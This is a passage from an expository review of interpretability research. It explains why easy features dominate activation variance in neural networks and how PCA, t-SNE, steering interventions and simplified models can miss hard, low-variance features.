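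The encoder results qualify the pattern but do not contradict the finding about equal roles. The features have equal roles only once the network has computed them and only has to output them. The decoder still has to process the encoder's output, and it uses some features to compute others. For example, sentence structure and depth are both answers, but the network must also use sentence structure to identify the nouns and depth to find the deepest bracket. Part of the variance that structural features explain in the encoder may reflect this additional use.

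### Images, and a reversal in ResNets

Image networks provide a clearer exception. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects, each with one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to classify all three properties. They used two kinds of *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. One was a plain stack of layers, and the other was a *ResNet*, which has *residual connections* that add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer.

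Colour is the easiest property to compute, since a single pixel of the object is enough to identify it. Both kinds of network learned colour first and shape last. In the plain networks, colour explained the most variance, as the earlier results would suggest. In the ResNets, colour explained the most only briefly before shape overtook it. The differences in variance explained were largest in the layer that pools information from across the image. They were smaller in the penultimate layer, but shape still explained the most variance there in the ResNets. Neither ease of computation nor order of learning therefore reliably predicts which feature will explain more variance.

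The ResNets did not favour shape in every task. In some later experiments, the images contained three objects. The network had to classify one of them and either ignore the other two or report whether they matched in colour, texture and shape.

| Task for the ResNet | Properties that explained the most variance after pooling |
|---|---|
| One object, ten classes per property | Shape |
| One object, two classes per property | Shape, by a smaller margin |
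| One object to classify and two to ignore, two classes per property | Colour and texture |
| One object to classify and two to compare, two classes per property | Colour and texture of the classified object |

Reducing the number of classes weakened the bias toward shape, but adding irrelevant objects reversed it. When the networks also had to compare objects, the properties of the single object explained more activation variance than the comparisons, which are harder to compute, in both ResNets and plain networks. Most of these differences had faded by the penultimate layer.

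The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour features that combine information from a large area, such as shape. The transformers' encoders, which also have residual connections, favoured features that span many items. But adding residual connections to the MLPs did not change the gap between easy and hard features. If the suggestion is right, the effect must depend on how a feature is spread over the input as well as on the architecture.

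### Architecture, optimisers and dropout

Most other changes to the MLP affected the size of the gap but not its direction. Deeper networks had larger gaps, while width made little difference. Networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, had somewhat smaller gaps than networks with the ReLU-like units used in the main experiment. Smaller initial weights made the gap slightly larger, which is the opposite of what the linear theory suggests. In that theory, starting near zero leads to nearly equal shares.

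The choice of *optimiser*, the rule that turns slopes of the loss into changes to the weights, also seemed unimportant at first. Lampinen and colleagues tried seven optimisers, including SGD and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. All seven produced large gaps in favour of the easy feature.

The results changed when Lampinen and colleagues added *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. With SGD and the related optimiser AdaGrad, the easy feature still explained more variance whenever the network learned the task. With Adam and most of the others, moderate or high rates of dropout either removed the gap or made the hard feature explain more variance. In their 2025 paper, they write that the biases "generally persist" under dropout, which is a fair description of most of their experiments, but they don't mention this reversal.

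Dropout could plausibly raise the hard feature's share of the variance. Because dropout can remove any unit during training, a network does better if it stores each feature in several units. As the last section showed, extra copies with smaller readout weights increase a feature's variance without changing the output. The network benefits most from copying features that are sparsely represented. This reasoning does not explain why the result should depend on the optimiser.

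The reversal also appeared only at the very end of training. When the networks had reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the hard feature, the easy feature still explained more variance with every optimiser. In the transformers that learned the letter task with dropout, the usual ranking stayed fairly consistent even after accuracy had passed 99%. Lampinen and colleagues did not test large models, but they expect them to resemble the MLPs earlier in training, because developers usually stop well before a model has fully converged on a complex task.

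### Evidence beyond these tasks

The researchers could measure each feature's share of the variance only because they had chosen the features themselves, which limits how far the results generalise. In natural images or text, nobody has a complete list of the features a network uses. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the gaps were larger in deeper MLPs, so it is unclear how the pattern changes with scale. All the tasks were classification tasks, and Lampinen and colleagues note that networks might learn features differently if they had to output continuous quantities.

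The experiments grew out of earlier work by two members of the team, Hermann and Lampinen. Their 2020 paper, *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, found that models trained to recognise both an easy and a hard feature had representations most like those of models that used only the easy one, and that the representations of easy features were more consistent from one training run to another. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review, which summarised the reviewers' opinions, raised concerns that the experiments had not controlled how difficult the features were and that the results might not carry over to realistic data such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

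The two-question experiment addresses the first concern, because the experimenter decides which function of the bits the network has to compute. On the second, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* that a ResNet trained on ImageNet learned simpler features earlier and relied on them more in its decisions. This pattern is compatible with the experiment's results, but because the network also used the simpler features more, it does not separate variance from use. Two of the researchers who ran the 2024 experiments also worked on the ImageNet study. The 2025 paper reuses the 2024 experiments, so it is not an independent replication, though the team has published a short notebook that lets others reproduce the basic result.

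Theoretical work has so far concentrated on a different kind of competition between easy and hard features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network trained to predict the XOR of two input bits when a third input is a simpler but unreliable clue to the same label. It tracks how quickly each unit's weights grow along the direction of the clue and along the directions that XOR requires, and proves that SGD prioritises the clue. Such a network can get many answers right without computing XOR. In the two-question experiment, the easy feature does not help answer the hard question, so the network has to learn both features, and the difference in variance remains after it has learned them.

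## Experiments on where the gap comes from

In the two-question experiment, the networks mastered the easy feature tens of thousands of training steps before the hard one. That head start may be why the easy feature explains more variance. Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation together with another, which is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways, and a regression on the feature's value alone captures only part of the resulting activity.

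### Learning the hard feature first

To separate the effect of a feature's difficulty from the effect of learning order, the researchers trained networks on one feature until they had learned it fully before adding the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap but did not close it. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but soon after the networks began to learn the easy feature, the easy feature explained more.

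Two networks can therefore give the same answers but divide their variance differently among the features because they learned them in a different order. Order also affected transformers that learned the letter task one feature at a time, though the effect just before the output looked weaker than in the MLPs. In the encoder, the ranking of the features barely changed after the first few were learned. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the encoder's activations were by then good enough for the later features.

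Order does not explain everything about the hard feature, whose representation stayed sparser even when the network learned it first.

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR is true when at least one of two bits X and Y is 1 but not both, which gives the formula

(X OR Y) AND NOT (X AND Y).

It is also true when one bit is 1 and the other is 0, in either order:

(X AND NOT Y) OR (Y AND NOT X).

Each formula suggests a hidden layer with two units.

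| Input XY | Network 1: OR unit | Network 1: AND unit | Network 2: "only X" unit | Network 2: "only Y" unit | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hermann and Lampinen used two networks that get XOR right on every input to show that the distances between inputs in two such networks can be negatively correlated. Network 1 subtracts its second unit from its first, and network 2 adds its two units. Network 1 has identical activations for 01 and 10, while network 2 has identical activations for 00 and 11. Each layer has lost information that the other keeps, so no transformation, linear or not, can turn one into the other. With squared distances, the correlation is exactly −1.

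The ways a network can encode a linear feature vary less. In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues note that all the natural encodings of such a feature, meaning those available to the smallest two-layer network that computes it, are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

In both XOR networks, XOR explains only a third of the variance, even though the layer does nothing but compute XOR. In network 1, the activations average (½, ½) when XOR is 0 and (1, 0) when it is 1, a shift with a squared length of ½. XOR itself has a variance of ¼, so it explains a variance of ¼ × ½ = 1/8, out of a total of 3/8 (3/16 for each unit). The other two-thirds lies along the direction in which both units rise together, which tracks how many of the bits are 1 and doesn't affect the readout. In network 2, the remaining variance tracks which of the two bits is 1.

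The share can be even smaller for four-bit parity. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a natural first step in computing it is to add up the four bits. Suppose a layer has four units, which turn on when at least one, two, three and four of the bits are 1, respectively. Adding the first and third units and subtracting the second and fourth gives the parity, but parity explains only a seventh of this layer's variance.

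### Counting every pattern of the relevant bits

Lampinen and colleagues replaced the feature's value in the regression with a *one-hot code* of the relevant inputs to capture this additional variance. Four bits can form 16 patterns, so the code has 16 entries. The entry for the current pattern is 1 and the rest are 0. The regression then fits a separate average activation for each pattern.

Every function of the four bits, including their parity, their sum and the AND of any two, is a weighted sum of these 16 entries. The regression therefore captures any encoding built from those bits alone, but it would miss encodings that mix them with other inputs. In both XOR networks, the equivalent regression with four patterns would explain all of the variance. The easy feature needs no correction, because its value already identifies its input pattern.

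The researchers combined this regression with the change in training order, using hard features that ranged from AND to parity.

| Training | Variance explained by the hard feature's value | Variance explained by all patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features from the start | Far less than the easy feature | Still much less than the easy feature |
| Hard feature first | Less than the easy feature, by a smaller margin | About the same as the easy feature, and slightly more in some cases |

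The two corrections together remove the gap, but neither is enough alone. The 2025 paper makes the slightly weaker claim that the two factors explain "most" of the gap.

The corrections probably work together because training on the hard feature first increases the variance that depends on its four input bits, and the broader regression attributes more of that variance to the hard feature. When a network learns both features from the start, there is too little of this variance for the broader regression to close the gap.

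The broader measure also showed the growth described in the last section when the order of learning was reversed. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the variance tied to that feature's input bits grew further as they learned the easy one. The growth therefore does not depend on the first feature being easy, which fits the idea that training amplifies whatever a useful unit already carries.

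### What counts as the hard feature

The size of the gap depends on how a researcher defines "the hard feature", because part of the missing variance belongs to intermediate steps of the computation. If the hard feature is only the parity of the four bits, there is a gap, and changing the order of training removes only some of it. If the hard feature includes everything the network computes from those bits on the way to their parity, there is no gap in a network that learns the hard feature first.

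The broad definition probably counts too much variance. Before any training, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did, although the networks could not yet compute parity. Some of the variance that the regression assigns to the hard computation may therefore be input that the random weights passed forward. The XOR networks are also a problem for this definition, because removing the hidden-layer variance that XOR does not explain would not change their answers.

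On the other hand, the narrow definition excludes activity that is there only because the network computes the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the word "bias" is debatable, since a network has to compute the two features differently. They keep it because the difference biases the conclusions that researchers draw from common analyses. The correction is also hard to apply elsewhere, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs a feature depends on, and the number of input patterns doubles with each additional bit.

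### Rare features

All the features so far were present in half of the examples. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained MLPs on two single-bit features and two parities, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. Across 32 networks, the rare features explained less variance than the equally difficult common ones, although the networks output all four perfectly.

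The researchers suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features receive more updates during training. But rarity would lower the variance a feature explains even if it had no effect on the network, because that variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the feature is present. This factor is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so a common feature explains about 2.8 times as much variance as a rare one that shifts the activations equally far.

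The test inputs had the same mix of features as the training inputs, so this factor affects the measured shares. Only a ratio above 2.8 would indicate that the network moves the activations less for a rare feature. A direct test would measure all four features on inputs where each is present half the time.

### Features with many values

Features with more possible values, such as the identity of a noun, also tended to explain more variance. Lampinen and colleagues reason that this happens because each value effectively has its own output.

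A binary feature has two average activations, one for each value, and they differ along one direction. Three equally distant averages form a triangle, which spans two directions, and k equally distant averages span k − 1. If every two averages are a distance d apart and all values are equally common, the variance along each direction is d²/(2k). A feature with ten values then explains 1.8 times as much total variance as a binary one, but only a fifth as much along any single direction. PCA could therefore rank the binary feature first even though it explains less variance overall.

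The averages may also be farther apart. To get a probability of 99%, the right answer's output has to exceed the other answer's by about 4.6 when there are two possible answers, and each of the others' by about 6.8 when there are ten. With readout weights of the same size, the averages have to be about 1.5 times as far apart when there are ten answers. Together with the additional directions, this would raise the variance almost fourfold, assuming the network is equally confident on both features.

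### Why networks learn simple features first

The training-order experiment shows that order matters, but not why networks normally learn the easy feature first. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a general explanation. A *saddle* is a point where the slope of the loss is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Training slows down near a saddle, then speeds up as it leaves. The paper shows how a network can pass a series of saddles, and at each one its function needs only a few of its units. In this theory, a function is "simple" if a network can achieve it with few effective units, which for a ReLU network means a function with few kinks.

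In linear networks, the order depends on how strongly inputs and outputs are correlated. Suppose the weights start at a tiny size ε, and that two modes have correlations of strength s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the larger. Each mode grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength. By the time the stronger mode reaches a size of about 1, the weaker has reached only about

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

If ε is 0.001 and s₂ is half of s₁, the weaker mode is still at about 0.03.

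No single bit is correlated with parity, so a linear network has no correlation to amplify. This fits the order of learning and the long plateau before the networks learned parity, but it does not explain why the gap lasts. In a linear network that starts from tiny weights, two equally strong outputs end with equal variance no matter how the network reached them. An early lead also does not explain the ResNets that favoured shape.

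Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, explain why parity is much harder to find than to represent. Once a network has identified the k relevant bits, a layer of roughly k units can represent their parity, however many irrelevant bits there are. To find the relevant bits from noisy gradients, the network needs many different response patterns in its hidden layer, many fresh examples, or some of both. In an idealised two-layer network with D input bits, the number of patterns multiplied by the number of examples must reach about D^(k−1), ignoring constants and logarithms. By this formula, doubling the input length makes the requirement eight times larger for four-bit parity but leaves it unchanged for a single bit.

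Singh and colleagues suggest that a network may lose the additional variety once it has learned the feature. If some variety remains, part of it could appear as variance that depends on the four bits but not on their parity. The all-patterns regression would capture that variance.

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* reaches a similar ordering through a measure called the *leap*, which is lower for functions that a network can build up in small steps. It conjectures that learning time grows as a power of the input length, and that the exponent equals the leap when the leap is at least 2. It proves a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. It is less clear how far such theories apply to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that nobody has fully established the link between saddle-to-saddle learning and specialised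 attention heads in realistic transformers.

### Why an early lead could last

The gap may arise because networks reuse units they have already trained. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) treats a ReLU network as a *gated* linear network, in which the input determines which linear pathways are active. It finds that, on tasks with several contexts, ReLU networks tend to learn structured representations that can be reused between contexts, partly because reuse speeds up learning. The effect grows with the number of contexts and hidden layers. Reuse could explain why, in the two-question experiment, the units with the most hard-feature variance had started with the most easy-feature variance. It would also fit the larger gaps in deeper networks, though the paper did not study easy and hard features with equal roles.

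*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) may also help explain why the gap was larger in deeper networks and in those with smaller initial weights. It studies how a deep network with tiny initial weights leaves its first saddle. Along the fastest way out, the deeper layers are nearly linear and carry mostly one direction of activity. If that direction carries the easy feature, the easy feature begins with almost all of the variance in those layers. The theorem covers only this first escape, not how the variance changes once the network learns a second feature.

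Lampinen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Morwani and colleagues, which suggests that some representation biases arise because networks learn *maximum-margin* solutions. An output's margin is how far its weighted sum lies on the correct side of the threshold. A maximum-margin solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given total size of the weights.

A simplified calculation shows how this could favour easy features. Suppose that the two features use separate weights, that both outputs need a margin of m, and that L layers of weights come before the activations. If a feature has scale α in the activations, its squared readout weights are about m²/α². Its squared weights in the earlier layers are about cα^(2/L), where c is larger for a feature that is harder to build. The sum of the two terms is smallest when

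α² = (Lm²/c)^(L/(L + 1)).

The feature's variance is proportional to α², so a feature that is harder to build, meaning one with a larger c, gets less variance and a larger readout weight. When L is 1, a tenfold gap in variance requires a hundredfold difference in c. When L is 4, as in the two-question network, about an eighteenfold difference is enough. The calculation predicts both the direction of the gap and its growth with depth. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the order of learning has a measured effect, and it would have none if training always reached a single best solution.

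The activation function also affects how much of a layer's variance each feature explains. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks to sort clusters of inputs into classes. With tanh units, the hidden layer mostly reflected the classes. With ReLU units, it kept more of the differences between clusters in the same class.

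A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that turn it on, so training strengthens its initial selectivity. A tanh unit's output levels off in both directions, so the unit learns little from inputs to which it already responds strongly. This keeps it from specialising in one cluster. When Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU so that it levelled off too, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

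Lampinen and colleagues use this result to interpret the slightly smaller gap they found with tanh units. The two features have the same output structure and differ only in how they depend on the input, so a layer shaped more by the outputs should represent them more equally. Tanh reduced the gap only slightly, so the input structure that ReLU units preserve probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

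## Interventions on trained networks: what is lost when low-variance directions are removed

A feature's share of the variance measures how much a layer's activations change with the feature, but not whether the network's outputs depend on those changes. Lampinen and colleagues tested this dependence by editing the activations of a network trained to answer two questions and checking which answers changed.

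### Pushing activations along a feature's direction

For each feature, the researchers subtracted the activations their regression predicts when the feature is absent from those it predicts when the feature is present. This gives the feature's *difference vector*, the same shift d that determines its variance share. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this vector for every test input and recorded both answers. Researchers often build "steering vectors" for language models in the same way.

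A large enough push along the easy feature's vector flipped the easy answer for every input and changed none of the hard answers. A push along the hard feature's vector flipped every hard answer, and it changed easy answers only when it was extremely large. The hard answers flipped under much smaller pushes than the easy answers did. The network therefore uses both features, including the hard one, which explains only a twentieth of the variance.

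The variance shares predict this difference in size. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, so it explains a variance of ‖d‖²/4. If V is the layer's total variance, shares of 50% and 5% give

‖d‖² = 4 × 0.50 × V = 2V for the easy feature, and

‖d‖² = 4 × 0.05 × V = 0.2V for the hard one.

The easy feature's vector has length 1.41√V and the hard feature's has length 0.45√V, which gives the factor of about 3.2 mentioned earlier. Here √V is the typical distance of an input's activations from the average. If each output's threshold lies midway between the average activations with and without its feature, pushing an average input's activations by half the vector's length flips the output. That push is about 0.71√V for the easy feature and 0.22√V for the hard one.

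Some of this result is mathematically unavoidable, at least in the penultimate layer. Each output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, with weights w, so adding d to the activations changes the output by w·d. This change equals the output's average over inputs with the feature minus its average over inputs without it. For the feature's own output, the difference is positive whenever the network answers correctly, so a large enough shift along d must flip every answer. For the other output, the difference is close to zero unless that output depends on the wrong feature. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their demonstrations are mathematically necessary and say they include them for clarity. However, the two features differ in how far the activations must move before an answer flips, which correct answers alone don't determine.

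### Keeping and dropping principal components

The next experiment used PCA to reduce a network's activations to their top few components, then passed the result to the network's unchanged readout. With two components, the network still answered every easy question correctly. Its accuracy on hard questions stayed at chance until at least four components were kept.

When the researchers instead dropped the highest-variance components and kept the rest, the pattern reversed, with the easy answers failing first and the hard answers surviving the loss of more components. The network therefore needs the high-variance components for the easy answers and the low-variance components for the hard ones.

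Three components were not enough here, although in the plots described earlier parity separates the points along the third component of a network with one easy feature. The two results need not conflict, even for a single network, because someone looking at a plot can draw a new boundary wherever the points separate, while the network's readout keeps the fixed weights and threshold that suit the complete activations. If the third component supplies only part of the output's usual variation, the weighted sum may stay on the same side of the threshold for every input.

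PCA ranks directions by variance alone. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which studies how to remove units from a network, gives a condition under which variance is a safe guide. Replacing a unit's activation with its average raises the loss by about

½ × curvature × variance,

where the curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the activation moves. If all units in a layer have the same curvature, the ones with the least variance are the cheapest to remove.

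The two-unit network from the theory section, with activations (3a, b) and readout weights of 1/3 and 1, violates this condition. With a squared-error loss, the curvature is proportional to the square of the readout weight, so the units have variances of 9 and 1 but curvatures of 1/9 and 1. Removing either unit increases the loss by the same amount, because the network loses one of its two answers. Judging by variance alone, one would predict that removing b increases the loss by only one-ninth as much as removing the other unit. The error can be far worse in larger models, as Salfati's result for GPT-2 showed.

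*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out a further limitation of PCA. Its components must be at right angles, while the features in a network are often correlated or partly overlap. One component may then mix several features, and one feature may be spread over several components.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would replace one bias with another. Most directions in the penultimate layer have no effect on the outputs, so equal weighting would mainly amplify noise.

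### Looking for the hard feature in a plot

The easy features pushed parity further down the list of components and also took up more components than they needed. With a single easy feature, the first two components both separated its two values, although one direction is enough to do this. Lampinen and colleagues found this surprising. It can happen when other variation in the same plane rotates the two components, so that the line between the cluster centres lies at an angle to both.

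The researchers also tried *t-SNE*, a method that plots points in two dimensions so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. Unlike PCA, it is nonlinear, and it gives little weight to large distances. With one or two easy features, the t-SNE plots separated the two values of the hard feature more clearly than the top components did. With four easy features, the easy ones still formed very clear clusters, but the hard one would have been difficult to find if the researchers had not marked its values with different shapes.

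Counting the clusters suggests why. One hard and four easy yes-or-no features have 32 combinations of values. Combinations that differ only in the hard feature are the closest together, so the activations form 16 pairs of nearby clusters. t-SNE does not preserve the direction in which each pair is split, so even if every pair stays visibly split, a viewer could not easily tell that the same feature divides all 16.

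Real networks compute far more than five features. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a network with tens or hundreds of features, the easier ones would hide some complex but important ones in any typical plot.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In the two-question network, the damage from discarding components shows up immediately, because half of the answers become guesses. In other models, the damage can stay hidden until they receive a new kind of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on bracket strings like those described earlier, with up to ten levels of nesting, but the task was now to predict the next symbol. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

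A transformer looks up earlier symbols through *attention*. Each position in the string produces a *query* vector and a *key* vector, and draws most of its information from the earlier positions whose keys best match its query. The model had two layers with one attention mechanism each, and its keys and queries had 32 dimensions. It appeared to work much like an algorithm that people had already written for the task, in which the first layer calculates the nesting depth at each position and the second uses the depth to find the matching bracket.

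Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They projected the keys and queries onto the few directions that capture most of their variation, using a method closely related to PCA.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They left the keys and queries alone but gave all the attention to the single best-matching position, which they call *one-hot attention*.

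They used 1,000 training strings to find the directions and clusters, then tested the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. Some test strings had familiar patterns of opening and closing but different kinds of bracket, some had new patterns, and some had deeper nesting than any in training. The original model's accuracy was 100% on the familiar patterns, nearly 100% on the new ones and about 75% on the deeper strings.

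| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few high-variance directions | Almost the same predictions as the original | Clear divergence | Clear divergence |
| Cluster centres | Fairly close to the original | Poorer match | Poorer match |
| One-hot attention | Close match | Close match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions reproduced nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often gave different answers from the original, which still answered almost perfectly. Tests on familiar patterns alone would therefore have made the other 28 dimensions seem unimportant. The strings with familiar patterns were also shorter, with at most 30 symbols, which could have made the original's predictions easier to approximate. But the simplified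 model also matched the original less well on short strings with new patterns, which were tested separately.

The simplified models' errors suggest what the discarded dimensions encoded. When they erred, the models tended to attend to a bracket whose depth was off by an even number. The third-strongest direction in the keys and queries distinguished odd depths from even ones, and this distinction survived the simplification while finer differences in depth did not. Parity is easy to compute in this task because every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd exactly when the position in the string is odd.

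On the deeper strings, the original model and a version simplified to eight dimensions made similar mistakes at shallow depths. At depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, the original often succeeded where the simplified version failed. The simplified version could therefore help explain some of the original's mistakes within the training range, but not its behaviour beyond it.

#### The same test on computer code

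Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers, which had four layers of four attention heads each and predicted the next character in Java code. They reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time to fewer dimensions and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters the original model had predicted correctly. The simplified models matched the originals more closely on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The difference was statistically significant for every number of dimensions they tried.

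The gap was larger for closing brackets and for characters in names that had appeared earlier in the code, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often guess from the nearby text. The largest effect came from one head that seemed to work as an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Reducing such a head to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the unseen languages.

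Other unfamiliar inputs produced little or no gap. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the type of bracket in real code is often predictable from context. Transformers trained to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands showed no gap when the test used a familiar verb in new combinations, and a small but consistent one when it used longer sequences.

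#### Low variance as a possible explanation

These results resemble those from the two-question network, and Friedman and colleagues suggest a connection. The features that the models need for unfamiliar inputs may be rare or hard to compute, so they explain little variance and disappear when researchers keep only the strongest directions. But Friedman and colleagues did not identify those features or measure their variance, so low variance remains an unconfirmed explanation for the gaps.

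Friedman and colleagues also suggest a simpler possible explanation, which is that they chose the directions using only training strings, and these never go beyond depth 10. A direction that distinguishes depth 12 from depth 14 may hardly vary in those strings, so the method would miss it even if it varied a lot in deeper ones. Including deeper strings when choosing the directions would then close the gap, but it would not help if the needed features have low variance on those strings too. Friedman and colleagues think that better data would help in some cases, but they did not test this by choosing directions with deeper strings included.

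Simplifying a model can also improve its performance. On the deepest strings, the original model sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket but still answered wrongly, because it spread too much attention over other brackets. One-hot attention removes this interference by putting all the attention on the highest-scoring position. As a result, anyone who studied only the simplified model would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

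### What later classifiers learn from the activations

High variance can mislead researchers, and it can also affect what a system learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of trained networks. The easy and hard features predicted the new label equally well. The researchers then tested which feature the classifiers followed on inputs where the two disagreed.

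When both features were weak predictors of the label, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied more and more on the easy feature. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

A simplified calculation could explain this. Suppose the activations carry the easy feature as αa and the hard one as βb, where a and b are each +1 or −1. A linear classifier learns a weight for each feature. The easy feature's influence on the answer is α times its weight, and a step of gradient descent changes that weight in proportion to α, so the influence grows at a rate proportional to α². If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, its influence initially grows ten times as fast.

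The hard feature's final influence depends on how reliable the two features are. If each matches the label 60% of the time, the easy feature alone leaves many errors, and training keeps increasing the hard feature's influence until the two are about equal. If each is 99% reliable, the easy feature soon removes nearly all the errors, leaving little training signal to increase the hard feature's influence.

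The difficulty of computing the features cannot directly explain the preference, because the original network has already computed both and a linear classifier can read either one. Variance is the most likely cause, but the experiment did not isolate it, since the hard feature was also represented more sparsely. A more direct test would be to scale up the activations along the hard feature's direction until the two variances matched, and then train new classifiers.

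Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the same process may operate inside a network during training. Later layers learn from the activations of earlier ones, so they may favour whichever features already have the most variance there. The differences in variance would then be both a result and a partial cause of networks' well-known tendency to rely on simple features.

### What an intervention can miss

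Interventions give stronger evidence of use than variance does, but researchers have to decide where to intervene. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose directions or units they have already identified with PCA, regression or clustering. If those methods miss a low-variance feature, researchers won't test it. Successful interventions on the remaining features would confirm that each one matters, but not that the list is complete. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where the light is best.

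A large change to one feature can also hide the contribution of another. For example, a network might answer yes when the score 3e + s is positive, where the obvious cue e is 1, 0 or −1 and the subtle cue s is 1 or −1. When e is zero, s alone decides the answer. Adding 2 to e on every input raises the score by 6, so even the lowest possible score, −4, becomes positive, and every answer is yes. Subtracting 2 makes every answer no. In this test alone, e appears to control the answer completely, and there is no sign that s ever matters.

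Lampinen and colleagues call this problem *causal preemption*, a term from the philosophy of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Removing Billy's throw therefore changes nothing unless Suzy's is also removed. Something similar happens in language models, where *backup heads* take over a task when researchers disable the attention heads that normally perform it.

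If two rocks hit a target at the same moment and either alone would break it, removing just one makes no difference, so a researcher who tests one cause at a time will miss both. Mueller calls this *overdetermination* and notes that it had not yet been found in large language models. The effects of redundant parts of a network more often add together, so removing one part still has a measurable effect.

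Testing every combination of components would solve both problems, but a layer with only 64 components has about 18 billion billion combinations. Mueller recommends varying the inputs, removing components when they are active, and activating them when they are not. Varying the inputs matters in the example above because removing s has an effect only when e = 0.

An intervention can also mislead in the opposite way, by changing the answer through a route that the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a small ReLU network, where three units feed an output that separates class A from class B. On natural inputs, the first two units turn on only for class A, and the third never turns on. Adding the difference between the two classes' average activations turns every B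 answer into an A, but for one of the two kinds of class-B input, it does so only by turning on the third unit.

A push applied just before a linear readout cannot turn on later units, because there are none. In earlier layers, turning on later units is a particular concern when the push is along a low-variance direction. Natural activations vary little along such directions, so a push that would be ordinary along a high-variance direction can take the activations far outside their usual range.

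Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions succeed in this way. They added hidden units to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and set the units to stay inactive on every test prompt. They then ran an automated search for directions that would change the model's answer. In one version, they excluded the 32 highest-variance directions and the direction that an ordinary search had found. The search still succeeded, but mostly by activating the added units.

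In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units being active outside their natural range. In one set-up with Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% with the restricted search. The test can miss cases where every unit stays within its natural range but the combination is unusual. Changing an output by pushing along a low-variance direction is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the network normally uses that direction, especially if an optimiser chose it.

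Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of what the system does. In the two-question network, a researcher who had found only the easy feature would notice that pushing activations along its direction never changes the second answer, so something else must control that answer, even if it hasn't shown up in any plot. A brain or a large language model has too many behaviours to check them all this way, so some missing features would probably go unnoticed.

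## Pretrained vision and language models

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the features and decided what the network had to do with each one. Nobody does this for a network trained on photographs or web text. Such a network may rely more on easy features than on hard ones, so easy features could explain more variance because the network uses them more.

### Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

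In the ImageNet study, Fel and colleagues first extracted features from a ResNet50, a 50-layer ResNet. From the penultimate layer's activations on 1.2 million images, they learned a *dictionary*, a list of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activations. It had 10,000 directions, about five times as many as the layer has units. Each direction counts as a feature, and its value z on an image is its non-negative weight in the sum for that image. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's approximation preserved over 99% of the network's predictions.

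They then scored each feature by how early in the network a linear probe can recover it:

complexity = 1 − average over layers of (Var(z) × R²).

Here R² measures how well a probe predicts z from a layer's activations, whereas the variance share comes from predicting the activations from z. A feature's complexity score is low if probes can recover it from the first layers onward and high if it appears only near the end of the network. Detectors for grass, sky and lines scored as simple, while those for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

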